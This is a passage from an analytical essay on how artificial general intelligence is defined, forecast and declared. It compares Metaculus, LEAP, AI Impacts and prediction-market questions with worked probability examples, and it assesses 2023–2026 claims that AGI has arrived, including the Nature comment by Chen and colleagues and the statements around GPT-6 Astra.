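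Whether Astra is a Competent AGI remains undecided because Morris and colleagues never specified which tasks a system has to pass or what percentage of them.

### Can more evidence settle the dispute?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will always disagree about how to apply certain words, such as "art" and "democracy", even if none of them is confused. To call a country democratic is partly to praise it. The word also covers several things, including elections, equality and taking part in public life, and people rank these differently. More facts about the country won't make them agree on the ranking. Gallie called such ideas essentially contested concepts.

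Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that AGI at least partly fits Gallie's account of an essentially contested concept. "Intelligence" is a word of praise for something with many parts, and the rival groups know that others use the word differently. The fit may be incomplete, because Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. Even a partial fit is enough to predict that better models alone will not end the argument over what AGI means.

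Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against six families of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the performance-based family supported the claim. Three others did not, including Chollet's and the psychometric family, which includes the Hendrycks score. Under the economic family, the claim could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and the last family does not allow a yes-or-no answer. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is an example rather than a measurement of how much the field disagrees.

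The natural reply is that a stated definition makes the question answerable. Astronomers knew Pluto's orbit and approximate size, but no further observation could tell them whether to call it a planet. In 2006 they voted on a definition that excluded it. People who dislike the result can object to the definition, but the question has an answer under it. In the same way, "Does GPT-5 score 100% on the Hendrycks test?" has an answer, which is no.

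This reply is good enough for anyone who wants to make or check a forecast, but it doesn't show which definition deserves the name. There may be no general answer to that, because an employer and a safety regulator have reason to care about different abilities. But much of the present disagreement comes from vague wording, which is a simpler cause than the one Gallie describes and could be fixed by writing more carefully. Two people who both accept the charter can reach opposite verdicts on the same model because phrases such as "most economically valuable work" are open to different readings.

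Capability evidence can also settle more than the contested-concept argument suggests. If a system met all six definitions in the table, there would be little left to argue about except the date it became an AGI. Huxiu goes too far in the other direction. It treats the disagreement over Astra as proof that AGI has not arrived, arguing that the dispute would vanish if it had. But people who hold different definitions would still disagree about whether a system that met four of the six was an AGI.

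### Who benefits from the term

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the attempt to define AGI. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat "AI" as a marketing term that lumps unrelated technologies together. They think the vagueness of AGI as a goal helps the companies that sell these systems to attract money and makes the replacement of workers look inevitable.

OpenAI has given them some support. When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that he was using it as the marketing term it has become. Not everyone has had an interest in an early arrival, however. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI, but Microsoft had a reason to prefer a late date because its rights to OpenAI's technology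 once depended on AGI not having arrived.

An answer from someone with an interest in it may still be right, but it is more important that outsiders can check it. A published test such as the AGI score allows this, because anyone can grade a model on it. Bender and Hanna's criticism is therefore strongest against announcements that come with no definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a related argument, that researchers should not organise their field around the term. Forecasters could similarly avoid the term by asking when a system will be able to do a particular job, such as running a company's payroll for a year without help.

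Bender and Hanna also object to treating intelligence as something that can be measured and ranked, an idea with a long history in eugenics and racism. This objection is harder to answer with a better definition. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Microsoft's study of GPT-4, originally took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement by 52 researchers. The statement defended much of the science behind *The Bell Curve*, a book notorious for its claims about race and IQ. The Hendrycks score also comes from the tradition of intelligence testing, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. A biased test does a machine no injustice, but the machine's score still depends on which abilities the makers of human intelligence tests thought worth measuring.

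## What forecasting questions about AGI actually predict

Forecasting questions about AGI use different events to mark its arrival. The event may be a machine having certain abilities, somebody demonstrating those abilities in public, a company announcing AGI, or a panel agreeing that it has arrived. Journalists often quote the answers to all of these questions as AGI dates, although forecasters could answer 2028 to one and 2050 to another without contradicting themselves.

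### The weaker Metaculus question

Many of these dates come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single software system to meet four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It scores at least 90% on a difficult set of the pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas.
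- It matches a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten past exams.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

None of this requires a robot. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027, with lower and upper quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. About 1,800 people had made predictions.

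Parts of the list look easy for the models of 2026, some of which prove new theorems. But a model trained on much of the web has probably been trained on more than ten SAT exams, though outsiders can't check this. A developer might have to train a model specially to meet the condition on school mathematics.

The Loebner Prize is a bigger obstacle because it no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the format of its finals up to 2018. Four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, then moved on to another pair, until every program had faced every judge. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. In 2019 the organisers held a very different contest without judges, and they then discontinued the prize.

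According to the essay, this is the hardest of the four conditions because the judges are trying to expose the machine. A judge who finds a weakness can spend the rest of the 25 minutes on it. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, GPT-5 passed for human in most 15-minute games, but the interrogators had less time and were not expert judges.

To pass as human, a very capable system also has to hide what it knows. Steve Worswick, whose program Mitsuku won the lesser bronze prize in 2018, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably say "no idea". A model that gave the exact figure would reveal that it was a machine. According to the essay, a little extra training could probably fix this. But a company selling an assistant has little reason to make it feign ignorance.

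So the question could stay open for years after the abilities exist. If a company had a model in 2027 that could meet all four conditions, somebody would still have to organise a contest like the old one, enter the model, and have the same model learn the Atari game. The company could not use a chatbot for the contest and a separate program for the game, because the rules require one unified system.

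Forecasters may have started to allow for this. Their median forecast in June 2025 was 7 February 2027, and it moved seven months later over the next 16 months, even though models improved greatly in that time. It seems unlikely that they had become less impressed by AI, but they may have noticed that nobody was preparing to run the test.

### The model car

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is the stronger question. On 26 October 2026, its median forecast was 8 November 2030, with quartiles in March 2028 and October 2036, and about 1,900 people had made predictions. A copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site, has the same title and gives the conditions in full.

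The first is a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges ask questions chosen to expose the machine. In the second, the system has to follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, using suitable moving parts such as a pair of arms bolted to a bench.

The third condition is a multiple-choice exam by Dan Hendrycks and others that covers 57 subjects. The system has to average 90% and get at least 75% in every subject. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it sampled from this exam, so a system that knew virology perfectly might miss the 75% requirement because it disagreed with the answer key. The fourth condition is to solve 90% of a set of programming problems, like those used in job interviews, on the first attempt.

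A single system must do all of this and be integrated enough to, for example, report its progress aloud while it builds the car. That excludes a collection of specialised programs, so the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe might not count even if it could do everything on the list.

The question resolves in whichever of three ways happens first. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every condition, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. A company could therefore settle the question without a demonstration, if people believed its statement.

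The date is set retrospectively. If a laboratory described its system in a paper in March 2029 and the committee ruled in 2031 that it qualified, the answer would be March 2029. A secret system would have no date until somebody described it publicly.

Backdating may also explain why the weaker question's lower quartile, 23 September 2026, was already a month in the past at the time of the forecast. Taken literally, forecasters saw a one-in-four chance that the qualifying event had already happened, although the question was still open. Some of them may not have updated old predictions, but some may also have thought that a good enough system might already be public and that someone would confirm it later.

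### What the 38-month gap measures

The medians of the two questions are 38 months apart. Only the stronger question involves a robot, but the Turing tests also differ, which could account for much of the gap. The 38 months may therefore overstate the extra time that forecasters think robotics needs.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers only a demanding Turing test, with no robot involved. In August 2025 its median was 10 March 2029. The weaker question's median was February 2027 in June 2025, and the stronger question's was April 2030 in February 2025, so those two were also 38 months apart. The Turing test median was 25 months later than the weaker question's. This comparison is rough because only 174 people had answered the Turing test question and its rules differ slightly from those of the stronger question.

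Requiring several conditions also makes the median date later, even if no single condition is especially hard. Suppose a question has four independent conditions, each with an 84% chance of being met by 2030. The chance that all four are met by then is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. The median date for the whole question is therefore about 2030, although the median for each condition is earlier. The real effect is smaller because the conditions are not independent, since a better model is likely to improve on several at once.

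The same people also did not answer both questions at the same time. A tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 shows how much this can matter. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, one question resembled the stronger Metaculus question but required the system to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of building the car. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, gave a median of 2060, and experts gave 2046. At the end of that October, the Metaculus median was earlier, at 2040, even though that question required the system to build the car with a robot.

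Another Metaculus question asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligence will appear. The median in October 2026 was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weak AGI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can assemble a model car. Few forecasters can have meant to predict that order. The superintelligence question had 357 forecasters, against 1,900 for the stronger AGI question, and medians from different groups can be inconsistent.

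To measure the effect of robotics, Metaculus would have to ask one group the stronger question twice, with and without the car.

### When a panel will agree

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, forecasts when its members will recognize that AGI exists. In the eighth survey, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists for the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did.

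The definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025, so the standard will not rise as workers get better tools. A system that outdid nearly all accountants, lawyers and programmers would still fail if it fell short in one other desk job.

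The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour, or up to $250 an hour for work that costs $50 an hour when a person does it. It must also be commercially available, so a system that a company kept for its own research could not count, however able it was. If the company released it three years later, the panel could not agree until then that AGI existed in this sense.

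The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. If it happened, the median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. The heading above these results in the institute's article leaves out the "if", and gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI. But experts left a 20% chance that the panel would not agree this century, so the figures have to be multiplied:

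- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. That is halfway between the 50% reached by 2050 and the 75% reached by 2065, so the year must lie between those dates. Linear interpolation puts it in the middle of 2057.

This is only an approximation, because it combines medians that may belong to different people. Take three invented panelists:

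| Panelist | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The median of the first column of figures is 80% and the median of the second is 50%. Multiplying them gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own overall probabilities is 27%. LEAP's 40% could be wrong for the same reason, and it could be too high or too low. Calculating the exact figure would require each panelist's answers.

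A forecaster who answers this question has to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2035, but thinks most colleagues won't agree that it qualifies until 2040, should answer 2040. These colleagues are AI specialists and practised forecasters judging desk work, so the lack of a human body is unlikely to delay their agreement. They are more likely to disagree about whether the system really beats the best tenth of professionals in every job.

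An earlier LEAP question shows how such a design can confuse people. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objects that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" will give the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure of it. The institute corrected its wording. The AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half will agree.

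A LEAP report co-author defended this kind of question in the discussion, arguing that it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. That is a fair point, since nobody can reward a forecast about whether AGI "really" exists until someone decides whether it does, and a vote at least produces a result.

The institute's 2022 tournament left the decision to one person, asking when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, a larger group of them gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant that cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour or had transformed the world as deeply. Experts gave 45.5% by 2050 and 25% by 2070. Both groups gave the second event a lower probability even though it had 20 more years to happen. They apparently thought Bostrom would call something AGI well before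 it could replace all human labour.

### Tasks and occupations

Wording had an even larger effect in a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers predictions made by 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

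The 69-year difference is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions included physical work, and both asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions besides the wording. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, people also had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job first probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs.

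The forecasts also depended on how the question was phrased. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and the other half estimated the probabilities for fixed years. For the tasks question, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away (roughly 2040), and the second group's was 34 years away (roughly 2057). The 2047 forecast combines the two.

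These are forecasts of feasibility, which can come even earlier than the existence date described in the first section. The occupations question required only that "machines could be built" to do the work, so its condition could be met without anyone building such a machine, let alone noticing it.

The survey is now mainly useful as history. The forecast date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one, and much has happened since. No successor of the same size had appeared by early 2026, when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) called it the most recent large survey of experts. LEAP is the closest replacement, but it asks about a different event.

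AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The participants were a different group, whose expectations the organisers call fairly aggressive, and the question left out physical tasks, so the result does not show that expert opinion moved 17 years.

### Waiting for an announcement

Some markets depend entirely on what a company says. On Kalshi, an American exchange, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 64 cents suggests a probability of about 64%. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page on a cryptocurrency wallet's site, reproduces the rules of one such contract. A company must officially announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, in those terms. Claims of an "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" system, or of work "toward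 AGI", do not count. Major business news sources must cover the company, but it does not have to define AGI or show that its system meets any standard.

In June 2026 the market put the chance of such an announcement at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. LEAP's experts had just given figures that imply about a 20% chance of panel agreement by 2039. Both forecasts could be right, because dozens of companies could make an announcement, and making one is much easier than persuading a sceptical panel.

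The prices are not exact probabilities, though. If they were, the chance of an announcement during 2029, given none before, would be 7/36, or 19%, and the corresponding chance for 2030 would be only 2/29, or 7%. Companies seem unlikely to become so much more reluctant to make one in 2030. More likely, buyers pay less for the later contract because it ties up their money for longer.

A second contract, in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, has even simpler rules. It pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is also the source for verifying the outcome. The company's lawyers and marketing staff could therefore affect the result as much as its researchers. Traders could reasonably disagree about whether Greg Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" counts as an announcement.

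Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system *exists* that can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. On a strict reading, a model finished in 2028 and first tested in 2031 would make the answer 2028. The Metaculus question about such a test uses the date on which somebody publishes credible evidence of a pass, so the same model would make its answer 2031. The Manifold question comes closest to a pure existence forecast, but it can't be resolved until someone finds out what the model could do. Although its title refers to AGI, it requires only the ability to pass a Turing test.

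### "AGI 2027"

A forecast can also give a date without specifying what event would fulfil it. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, came out on 8 October 2026 with nine predictions for the following year. Its *AI predictions for 2027* gives the last one in full as "AGI 2027."

State of AI Report is more accountable for its predictions than most reports. It has graded 69 of them since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. One of its 2025 predictions was that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by AI agents, while spending on advertising by AI agents reached $5 billion. Agents did buy things, but neither figure was confirmed, so the report counted the prediction as a miss. Its account of past mistakes says that a forecast needs a date by which it can be proved wrong, which is a good standard.

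"AGI 2027" cannot meet it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), assesses all nine predictions and judges that public records would easily settle four of them, such as whether Visa or Mastercard adopts a rule about purchases by AI agents. Two are moderately difficult to grade, two are hard, and only the AGI prediction is impossible, because there is no definition to grade it against. It had already come true when it was made by the standard of Chen and colleagues, who think that current models qualify as AGI, but it will almost certainly fail by LEAP's standard.

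Lee defends the authors in two ways. The line may be more rhetoric than measurement, and leaving AGI undefined could be more honest than choosing a definition that decides the answer in advance. The first defence may well be true. The second is less convincing, because readers who dislike a stated definition can see it and allow for it. Without one, the authors could choose their definition at the end of 2027, when they know what happened.

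### Turning an existence forecast into a recognition forecast

With the events written out, the dates look less contradictory:

| Forecast | When made | What has to happen | Physical work? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | October 2026 | One system meets four conditions, including a Loebner-style test | No | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | October 2026 | Someone publicly describes a system that meets four harder conditions | Yes | Median November 2030 |
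| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AGI exists | No | Median about 2057, allowing for "never" |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | October 2023 | Machines could do every task | Yes | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | October 2023 | Machines could do every job | Yes | 50% by 2116 |
| Kalshi, any company | June 2026 | A company says it has AGI | No | 64% before 2029 |
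| State of AI Report | October 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 2027 |

Definitions do not explain all of the spread in forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But anyone comparing two forecasts should first convert them to the same kind of date.

The following example uses invented numbers to convert a forecast of when AGI will first exist into a forecast of when it will be recognised. A forecaster has chosen a definition of AGI and a panel to judge whether a system meets it. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the first qualifying system will appear in 2028, a 35% chance that it will appear in 2031, a 25% chance that it will appear in 2036, and a 20% chance that it never will. If it does appear, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the panel will take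 one year to recognise it, a 40% chance that it will take four years, and a 20% chance that it will take ten.

To find the chance of recognition by a given year, she takes each possible existence year, multiplies its probability by the chance that the delay is short enough, and adds the results:

P(recognised by year *t*) = Σ P(exists from year *e*) × P(delay ≤ *t* − *e*)

For 2032, a system from 2028 would have had four years, which is enough in 80% of cases, and contributes 0.20 × 0.80 = 16%. A system from 2031 would have had one year and contributes 0.35 × 0.40 = 14%. The total is 30%. The same calculation for other years gives this table:

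| By the end of | AGI exists | Panel has recognised it | Exists but unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| 2032 | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| 2035 | 55% | 44% | 11% |
| 2037 | 80% | 54% | 26% |
| 2041 | 80% | 75% | 5% |
| 2046 | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Her median year for AGI's existence is 2031 and her median year for its recognition is 2037, a gap of six years, although her median delay is only four. Adding four years to 2031 gives 2035, but the chance of recognition by then is only 44%. The sum gives too early a date partly because she thinks AGI may never arrive and partly because a few of the possible delays are very long.

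The table also shows how likely AGI is to exist if the panel has not announced it by the end of 2032. The chance of no announcement by then was 70%, made up of a 45% chance that no AGI exists and a 25% chance that one exists unrecognised. If there has been no announcement, the chance that AGI exists is therefore 25/70, or about 36%. That is still substantial, but lower than the 55% she would have given without knowing what the panel had said.

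She assumes that the delay does not depend on when AGI arrives. That may be wrong, because a system that arrives unexpectedly early could take longer to convince people, and the panel might have better tests by 2036. She also assumes that the panel never declares AGI before it exists. If the panel could make that mistake, there would be some chance of recognition coming before the existence date, and the panel's silence would be stronger evidence that AGI had not arrived.

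## How claims that AGI has arrived have been assessed

The forecaster in that example assumed her panel would never declare AGI too early. In reality, anyone can declare it, and several well-known people have done so since 2023. To judge such a claim, we need to know what the speaker means by AGI, which system they are describing, what evidence they offer and how well the claim holds up against the replies.

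### The claim of 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the leading language models of 2023, including ChatGPT and Claude, were general in the everyday sense of the word. They pointed to the range of subjects, tasks, kinds of data and languages the models could handle, and especially to the models' ability to take on a new task from a description. For example, a user could invent the word "equiantonyms", explain that it means opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for some. The model could answer "give" and "take" without any training on equiantonyms.

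They admitted that the models invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but said that a system without such flaws would be a superintelligence. This contrast is too simple, because a system can do arithmetic reliably and still have many other flaws. They also limited their claim to tasks that can be put into words and have a measurable result, which leaves out much of what makes a job difficult, such as working out what to do next. Morris and colleagues put the same models at the Emerging level, so the 2023 claim holds only if that level is enough to count as AGI.

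Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also suggested four reasons why so few people agreed with them: reasonable doubts about the tests, loyalty to a rival theory of intelligence, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economy. They did not list the lack of a human body. The wish to keep humans special comes closest, but someone with that wish would be just as reluctant to credit a humanoid robot with general intelligence.

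In their essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also separate two kinds of criticism that people often mix up. Some critics predict that a certain kind of AI will fail a good test, which we can check by running the test. Others insist that a system has to work in a particular way to count as intelligent, however well it performs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject the second kind because they think a good test should be enough, and if it isn't, they would improve the test.

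### The *Nature* comment

Chen and colleagues made a more careful case in *Nature* in February 2026. Johnson says their comment came from a year of discussion between four academics in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can still recognise clear cases, of which humans are the clearest. They ask us to judge machines by the evidence we would accept from a person.

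We infer that other people understand something from what they say and do, since we can't look inside their heads, and we become more confident as the evidence builds up. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Someone might pass one exam by memorising the answers, but memorisation is a less plausible explanation if they also do well in conversation, in research and on new problems. Chen and colleagues cite GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with proving theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later supported. They think sceptics who respond to every success by predicting failure at the next task show "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

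The strength of this inference depends on how independent the successes are. Suppose, for illustration, that a generally intelligent model would have a 90% chance of managing each of ten feats, and a model that had merely absorbed many similar examples would have a 50% chance. If the feats are independent, managing all ten favours general intelligence by (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. But if any model that manages one of them always manages the other nine, all ten are no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio is only 1.8 to 1. Exams and competition problems have a lot in common, so the real ratio should be well below 357 to 1.

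The successes also came from different models. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, while other models reached the gold-medal standard. The definition behind the claim that AGI has arrived is about what *a system* can do, so the claim requires evidence that one system can do all of this.

### Their answers to objections

Chen and colleagues answer many objections, and several philosophers criticised the answers on Daily Nous. One objection is that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model is just the ability to say what would happen if things were different, for example if an egg were dropped on a cushion instead of a stone floor. Ali Hasan pointed out that this reply conflicts with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Chen and colleagues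 don't address that argument.

Another objection is that the models do nothing until somebody asks. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when consulted but would still count as intelligent. Will Conner replied that *general* intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them. The oracle example doesn't address this. People can run a six-month project, which involves choosing many smaller goals. If that is a cognitive task, a system that can't do it lacks an ability the definition requires.

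Chen and colleagues respond to concerns about hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods confidently, by saying that people also have false memories. A commenter replied that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their answers are least reliable, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This is a better objection than counting errors, because knowing the limits of one's knowledge is a cognitive ability that researchers can test.

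On learning speed, they answer that someone who takes ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who masters it in one. That is true of chess skill, but the argument assumes that intelligence is skill. Chollet denies this, defining intelligence as the efficiency of learning. Learning speed also matters in practice, because an employer wants a worker who can learn a new job from a few weeks of instruction.

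Tim Maudlin went further and denied that behaviour alone could ever be enough to show that a machine is intelligent. A machine that looked up its replies in an enormous table, with a good reply listed for every possible typed conversation, would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin compared judging a machine to recognising fruit in a grocery. A glance is normally enough, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing fakes. In the same way, knowing how engineers built a machine can change what we can infer from its behaviour.

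The table shows that a system could in principle give good replies without being intelligent. But it would have to be larger than the visible universe, so no actual machine works that way. Maudlin answers that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good replies while being far smaller. His answer assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

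### The replies in *Nature*

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that we know how language models work but don't fully understand the human mind. Intelligence is therefore the only explanation we have for human behaviour. Engineers designed language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

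No machine could meet this condition, because a complete description of any machine's workings would account for everything it does. The same would be true of people if neuroscientists could fully explain the brain, and we would not conclude that people are not intelligent. "It predicts the next token" also describes what a model is trained to do and leaves open how it chooses the token. If the text so far is a hard mathematical problem, predicting the next step correctly may require solving it.

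In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their *Nature* reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues weakened the definition of AGI. In their view, the term originally meant flexible competence that holds up in new situations, while good scores may show only that a developer trained for the test. They cite an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but this hid a difference in judgement. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people became less confident, while the models tended to stay confident.

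This criticism is testable, so it can go out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's mathematical results of the time as a rapid search through existing techniques, partly on problems that had stayed open because few people had worked on them. But the invariant subspace problem, which an internal Anthropic model settled in late 2026, was well known and had been open for decades. Their description of AI's mathematics therefore no longer fits well, though a proof does not show whether a model can identify a doubtful news report.

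Other replies concern terminology. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have largely ignored psychometrics, the science of mental testing, which already has a definition of general intelligence. Psychologists use the term for a statistical pattern in which people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. A machine could pass tests in many fields without showing this pattern if its developers trained it for each field separately.

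Chen and colleagues make a good case that language models are general and often work at an expert level. But they don't show that the models can do *almost all* the cognitive tasks a human can, because a list of successes gives no information about tasks not on it. A model that has succeeded at fifty impressive tasks out of a thousand might be able to do nearly all the rest or hardly any. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that better scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) don't show that a system meets all the requirements of general intelligence when the benchmarks test only some of them.

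### Two views of the same models

Later that month a programmer named Gordon published the forum post *AGI is Here*, about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. He listed four things he would have expected in 2018 that an AGI could do: reason about new problems, make original plans, pursue goals (including some it sets itself), and make a reasonable attempt at most things people do. He thought the models could clearly do the first three. He considered the fourth debatable because they couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed that on the software and machinery around them. He called the models "minimum viable AGI", meaning a system just general enough to deserve the name.

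He gave no examples or test results, and when a commenter pointed this out he said he was not trying to make a rigorous argument. Other commenters thought he was generalising from programming, where the models were at their best. One noted that the models could work alone only on tasks that would take a person up to about 12 hours, and that they had no good way to keep learning. Another defended a stricter definition, under which a system is still narrow if it can't do something that an ordinary person can do at a computer.

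Todd, writing about the same generation of models, looked for tasks at which they were worse than almost everyone and found quite a few. The models struggled with projects lasting more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They lost money running a vending machine when customers tried to cheat them, and children could still beat them at Pokémon. Todd concluded that the models did not meet the definitions of AGI used by Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton or OpenAI.

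Evidence like this can refute a claim about "almost all" tasks, because one large group of failures is enough, but it goes out of date quickly. Todd also listed simple web navigation among the weaknesses, and by September OpenAI was showing a model that booked a tennis court while it worked on other things.

Gordon thought that better surrounding software would turn the models into full AGI. Todd replied that some of the gaps seemed to be in the models themselves, and that if the missing software was essential and nobody had built it, then nobody had built AGI. His second point seems right, because a system that could become AGI once more software is added is not yet AGI.

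Gordon and Todd both wanted people to take AI more seriously, but they disagreed about whether announcing the arrival of AGI would help. Gordon hoped it would make people pay attention. Todd feared that people who heard AGI was here and saw life go on as usual might decide it was never a big deal.

### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He added that readers should decide for themselves whether the model qualified as AGI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He was even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where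 he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. The Crusoe head had called the site's home town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia sold the chips for the data centre and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's launch posts listed test scores and did not use the term AGI.

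Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, that time using a definition based on a billion-dollar company (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). If he was right in March, Astra could not have been the first AGI in September, unless he had changed the definition in between.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also been inconsistent. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes him telling *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this spiritually and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. By September he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

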